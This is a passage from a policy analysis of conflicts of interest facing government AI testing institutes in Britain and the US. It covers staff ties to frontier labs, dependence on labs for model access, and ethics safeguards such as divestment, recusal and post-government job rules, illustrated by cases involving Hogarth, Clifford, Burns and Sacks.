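British MPs on the Public Accounts Committee made a similar complaint about tax in 2013, after taking evidence from the four largest accountancy firms, which lent staff to the Treasury to give technical advice on new tax laws. The committee said it had seen what looked like cases of "poacher, turned gamekeeper, turned poacher again". According to the UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013), the firms earned £2 billion a year from tax work in Britain. They had about 250 specialists in transfer pricing, the prices that parts of one company charge each other, while the tax authority, HMRC, had 65.

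Its main example was KPMG. *This is a ridiculous conflict of interest which should be banned* (Roxburgh, 2013) reports that the firm lent staff who advised on the "patent box", a lower tax rate on profits from patents, and that it later produced brochures presenting the rules as a way for businesses to cut their tax. Jonathan Bridges, the KPMG adviser the committee singled out, denied looking for loopholes for clients, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*.

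The government and the firms rejected the committee's account. In Tax Journal's *PAC's analysis 'bears almost no resemblance to reality'*, a senior HMRC official said secondees were few and senior officials directed them closely, though he accepted that they left "with some expertise". KPMG said its secondees did not write legislation or make policy. The Treasury later disclosed that the four firms had lent it eight people between 2012 and 2014. Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) cited the small number as evidence against the charge of undue influence. But even one adviser can learn a great deal about a new tax rule by helping to design it.

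The Treasury case is about secondments, unlike the research on patent examiners and SEC lawyers, but it is weaker evidence. The committee relied on hearings and examples. It did not compare laws that secondees had worked on with laws they had not, so it could not show that the secondments had changed the legislation. Its best-supported concern was how the firms could later use the knowledge their secondees had gained.

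### Depending on the labs for access

The UK institute would have a reason to avoid offending the labs even if it had never hired any of their staff. A company that disliked a report could send the institute its next model late or not at all.

The institute's brief loss of access to models in September 2026 showed how quickly that access can stop. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies had released two days before the news broke.

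Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated reason was to secure American systems before other countries received the models. Neither company was reported to be punishing the institute for a harsh result. The episode is therefore good evidence that the institute depends on others for access, but it doesn't show that this dependence has softened any of its findings. A lab that did retaliate would lose free expert testing and might look as if it had something to hide.

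Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind ties access to a wider relationship. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out a 36-month partnership in which the institute gets "priority technical access" to frontier models. It also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service, a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and early use of the company's scientific tools by British researchers. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force.

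A minister who hopes to use Gemini in schools may not welcome a finding that it is unsafe. The agreement says that taking part will not help or harm the company's bids for government contracts, but that protects fair purchasing, not the independence of test results. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 put some distance between its testers and the department that signed the deal.

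The institute's researchers also work directly with the company. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data, joint publications and projects on AI's economic effects and on monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, objects to such close ties. When AISI took its present name, Khlaaf (2025) wrote that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She was warning about superficial scrutiny in general and did not point to a test that a partnership had weakened.

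Staff ties and dependence on access would bias an institute's evaluations in different ways. Bias from staff ties would make former OpenAI employees more lenient towards OpenAI's models than their colleagues are. Bias from dependence would make the whole team more lenient towards companies that could withhold their models than towards developers that publish theirs for anyone to download. Outsiders cannot check for the first kind of bias without knowing who designed each test.

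## Safeguards against conflicts of interest and how they have worked

The institutes' staff mostly come under general ethics rules for public officials. Each rule deals with only some of the ways a lab could influence a tester.

| Safeguard | Influence it reduces | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden shareholdings and outside jobs, if somebody acts on the information | All of it, if nobody acts |
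| Divestment | Gains and losses on shares | Hope of a lab job, shared assumptions |
| Recusal | Favouritism in decisions about one lab | Favouritism in the design of general tests |
| Limits on sharing information | Leaks to a lab | Skills and general knowledge that people take with them |
| Cooling-off period on entry | Fresh loyalty to a former employer | Loyalty that outlasts the period |
| Cooling-off period on exit | The appeal of a lab job, the value of inside information | A job offer that the lab keeps open |
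| Exclusion of former lab staff | Their shares, loyalties and assumptions | Other people's hopes of a lab job |

None of these measures makes an institute less dependent on the labs for access to their models.

### Ian Hogarth's agreement

When Hogarth, the technology investor, became chair of the UK taskforce in June 2023, he owned shares in companies it might test. He agreed terms with the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the department later published them in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Officials judged four of his investments to be directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, the AI safety company Conjecture and the AI security company Lakera.

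Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had not considered it in scope. The price was the shares' value when he became chair in June 2023, so he could not profit from any later rise. If shares worth £1 million then had risen to £3 million by the time he sold, he would still have received £1 million. He made separate arrangements to receive no personal financial gain from his shareholding in Stability AI.

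He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share non-public information with his outside interests. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but withdrew from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The terms exempted passive minority stakes he held through a collective fund.

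The agreement dealt thoroughly with his largest conflicts, but outsiders have to trust the officials' judgement of what was in scope. DSIT named the four conflicting investments without giving their value, and did not list all the holdings it considered unrelated. The agreement also could not remove an investor's general interest in staying on good terms with the founders of AI companies.

Some of these terms would be easy to apply to a hundred technical staff. Everyone can promise confidentiality, and only those who own lab shares would have to sell them. Hogarth needed a fixed price because he sold after taking office, but a researcher who sold before starting work would not need one. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, though, and the institute competes with employers who hire people within about a week. Terms like those for Stability AI could avoid the delay, since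 a recruit could start at once and give up any later gain. Either way, former lab staff would lose the future growth of their shares as well as taking a large pay cut, and some would probably turn the job down.

Recusal would be harder to extend to researchers, because testing models is their main job, while a chair can hand an occasional purchasing decision to someone else. If two people in a team of six had to avoid Anthropic's models, the team would have to do every Anthropic test with a third fewer staff.

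### American rules on shares and former employers

Under the U.S. Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), it can be a crime for a US official to take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The law covers advice and investigations as well as decisions. It also applies to the financial interests of the official's spouse, minor children and outside employer, and of any organisation with which the official is negotiating a job.

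Someone on loan from a lab would therefore have a conflict of interest over that lab's models for the whole loan, and a tester could not examine a lab's model while discussing a job there. The law does not cover a tester who only hopes for a future offer.

According to the Office of Government Ethics summary *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), officials must withdraw from a matter if it would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their financial interests. How this applies to model testing is somewhat unclear, because the US centre cannot block a release. A tester who owned OpenAI shares might argue that a test result had no predictable effect on the share price. That argument would be weak if the test revealed a serious flaw just before a launch.

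A separate rule works as a cooling-off period for officials entering government. For one year, they have what OGE calls a "covered relationship" with their former employer. *Subpart E*, the Agriculture Department's guidance for its staff, gives the example of an official who left a company two months ago and now has to recommend the winner of a contract the company is competing for. The official may not make the recommendation, even after cutting all ties with the company, because a reasonable person could doubt their impartiality. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) extends the period to two years if the former employer made an exceptional payment before the official entered government, unless the government grants a waiver.

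The impartiality rule applies to matters that involve specific parties, such as a grant or a contract. CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* explains that it does not cover general rulemaking. By the same logic, someone who left OpenAI last month should stay out of a test of an OpenAI model but could help design a benchmark for every lab's models. However, a benchmark that neglected OpenAI's weak points would help the company just as much as a biased test would.

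Agencies can grant exceptions to both rules. To get a waiver for a financial interest, an official must first disclose it, and the person responsible for their appointment must decide in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect their work. The public can request a copy of the waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it.

Some permissions are very narrow, such as one on a White House (2023) list that allowed Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, to discuss national security with The New York Times although it had paid him $250 for an article. The waivers for David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, were far broader. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Sacks gave up some technology holdings, including xAI, but that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-linked companies. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government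 ethics at Washington University, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, the White House had to consult the ethics office about one waiver but made the final decision itself.

Sacks did not work at the US centre, but the same law covers its staff. An agency eager to hire someone from a lab would therefore also decide whether that person's shares mattered.

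Sacks was a "special government employee", a category for temporary officials who may serve up to 130 days. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2025), private companies may pay these officials for time spent on government work, but regular officials may not accept such pay. In principle, a lab could use this category to keep paying an engineer who spent part of the year at the US centre. The engineer would still need a waiver to work on the lab's own models.

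### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk science in Britain. It does not test AI models, but its chair, Matt Clifford, had advised the prime minister on AI and helped create the taskforce that became the UK institute. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, which would have given him duties to both a lab and a public body, much as a secondee has.

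Officials had known since 31 July that Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, planned to work for Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to Parliament that they had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be protections against Anthropic using information he gained at ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair was about to work for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled those dealings behind an "ethical wall" and that Clifford could not see them.

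Such a wall is a stronger safeguard than Hogarth's promise of confidentiality, because the person never receives the information. An AI institute could similarly deny a secondee access to rival labs' unreleased models, though the secondee would then be less useful.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called Clifford's plan "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal. Two days later, Clifford decided to resign as ARIA's chair. He said he did not want the new job to distract from its work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

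The government asked him to stay until 6 November under stricter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in the arrangements and asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures. He did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too large for recusal to resolve.

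Nobody accused Clifford of acting improperly, so there is no evidence that Anthropic's interests influenced ARIA despite his recusal. But recusal did not reassure Parliament. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and a decision about AI hardware, for example, could help Anthropic without mentioning the company. A chair who withdrew from every such decision would have little left to do. The problem would be worse for the director of an AI testing institute, because nearly all of the institute's work affects the labs.

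### Taking a job after government

Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover the jobs civil servants take after leaving government. Departments consider applications and can impose waiting periods or other conditions. DSIT (2026) published its decisions on four people who left between January and March 2026. All four had to avoid commercial discussions involving their new employer while they were still in government, and none could use privileged information afterwards. DSIT barred three of them from lobbying the government for their new employer for one year, and the fourth for two years.

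DSIT recorded no waiting period for any of them, and they started their new jobs between five and 18 days after leaving. The case closest to AI testing was that of Liam Wilkinson, the head of AI incubation, who became an AI engineer at the Tony Blair Institute after 13 days. He could still deal with officials on matters "aligned with government policy".

None of the four had a job title at the UK institute, and none went to a frontier lab. But the list covers only three months and mostly senior posts, so a researcher could have left the institute for a frontier lab without appearing in it. The institute joined the Cabinet Office in July 2026, so later departures would probably appear in that department's records.

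A lobbying ban does little to restrain a model tester, because a lab would probably hire the tester to build or test models. The lab would gain more from the tester's knowledge of the government's methods than from lobbying. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, made a related point about Clifford's move to Anthropic, arguing that taking detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position if the government later wants to argue for caution.

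A waiting period would give the institute time to change its tests, but it could be expensive. A researcher who had to wait six months for a £600,000 job would lose £300,000, about two years' pay at the institute's top salary below senior leadership. Many people would refuse a two-year government contract on those terms. The government could pay researchers during the wait, which would cost £72,500 each at that top salary.

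### The exclusion of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the US centre, then replaced him within days. Reports disagree about whether he had started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) said that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. An earlier version of the article had said that Burns would leave the centre. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials had asked him to resign as director. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job. Burns may have begun work before completing the formalities, which would explain some of the disagreement.

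The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

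None of these reports mentions shares or a fear that Burns would be lenient with Anthropic's models. Nor was the administration applying a general rule against former lab staff, since Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, remained the centre's head of AI safety. Such a removal can also create a new bias, because staff who see someone lose a post over an unpopular former employer have a reason to be harsh on that company's models.

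Fall then resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman took over as acting head three weeks after becoming director of NIST, the centre's parent agency. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported that there was still none in November. Dropping Burns deprived the centre of a director with recent experience of building frontier models, though it did not cause Fall's departure.

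### Stronger safeguards and their costs

A bill introduced in 2025 by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury would tighten the ethics rules for special government employees. According to Warren's office, under the bill any waiver for Sacks would have needed the ethics office's agreement, and he would have had to withdraw from more decisions and make his financial disclosure public.

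Extending public disclosure to ordinary testers would discourage recruits who want to keep their wealth private. An institute could instead state in each report how many testers had worked for the developer or owned its shares, without naming them. This would take little work and would help outsiders look for favouritism.

A ban on testing a former employer's models would resemble the American one-year rule. If Britain had had such a rule when Irving joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind, he could not have worked on that company's models in his first year. The institute would have lost his knowledge where it was most relevant. A less strict version would let former employees advise on how to set up a test but have colleagues run it and write up the findings.

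The UK institute would probably lose fewer recruits by limiting staff loans from labs, since the public records found so far show nobody there on such a loan. It could refuse loans entirely, or allow them only for research that does not involve other companies' confidential models.

Outside reviewers could catch a weak test whatever its cause. The UK institute plans to have METR review its July 2026 cyber incident. Reviewing the tests of every model before release would delay results when the institute may have little time to test, and each review would give more people access to sensitive findings. Reviews after publication would avoid the delay, but they would be difficult in the United States at present because in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, as Transformer reports.

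Higher government pay would make lab jobs less attractive by comparison. In the earlier example of a researcher hoping for a £600,000 lab job, raising the government salary from £145,000 to £300,000 would cut the researcher's expected financial loss from writing a harsh report by only about a third. Giving 100 people that rise would cost £15.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of the UK institute's budget.

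Other proposals would change the US centre's funding and authority. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of its parent agency and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft stalled because most Democrats objected to a provision overriding state laws. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that this bill would let the centre do its current work "maybe a little bit better".

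With a legal power to demand models, an institute would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access. But new legislation would take time, and companies might share less beyond what the law required. If an institute could also delay a release, labs would have much more to gain from influencing its staff, and weak rules on shareholdings and future jobs would do more harm than they do now.
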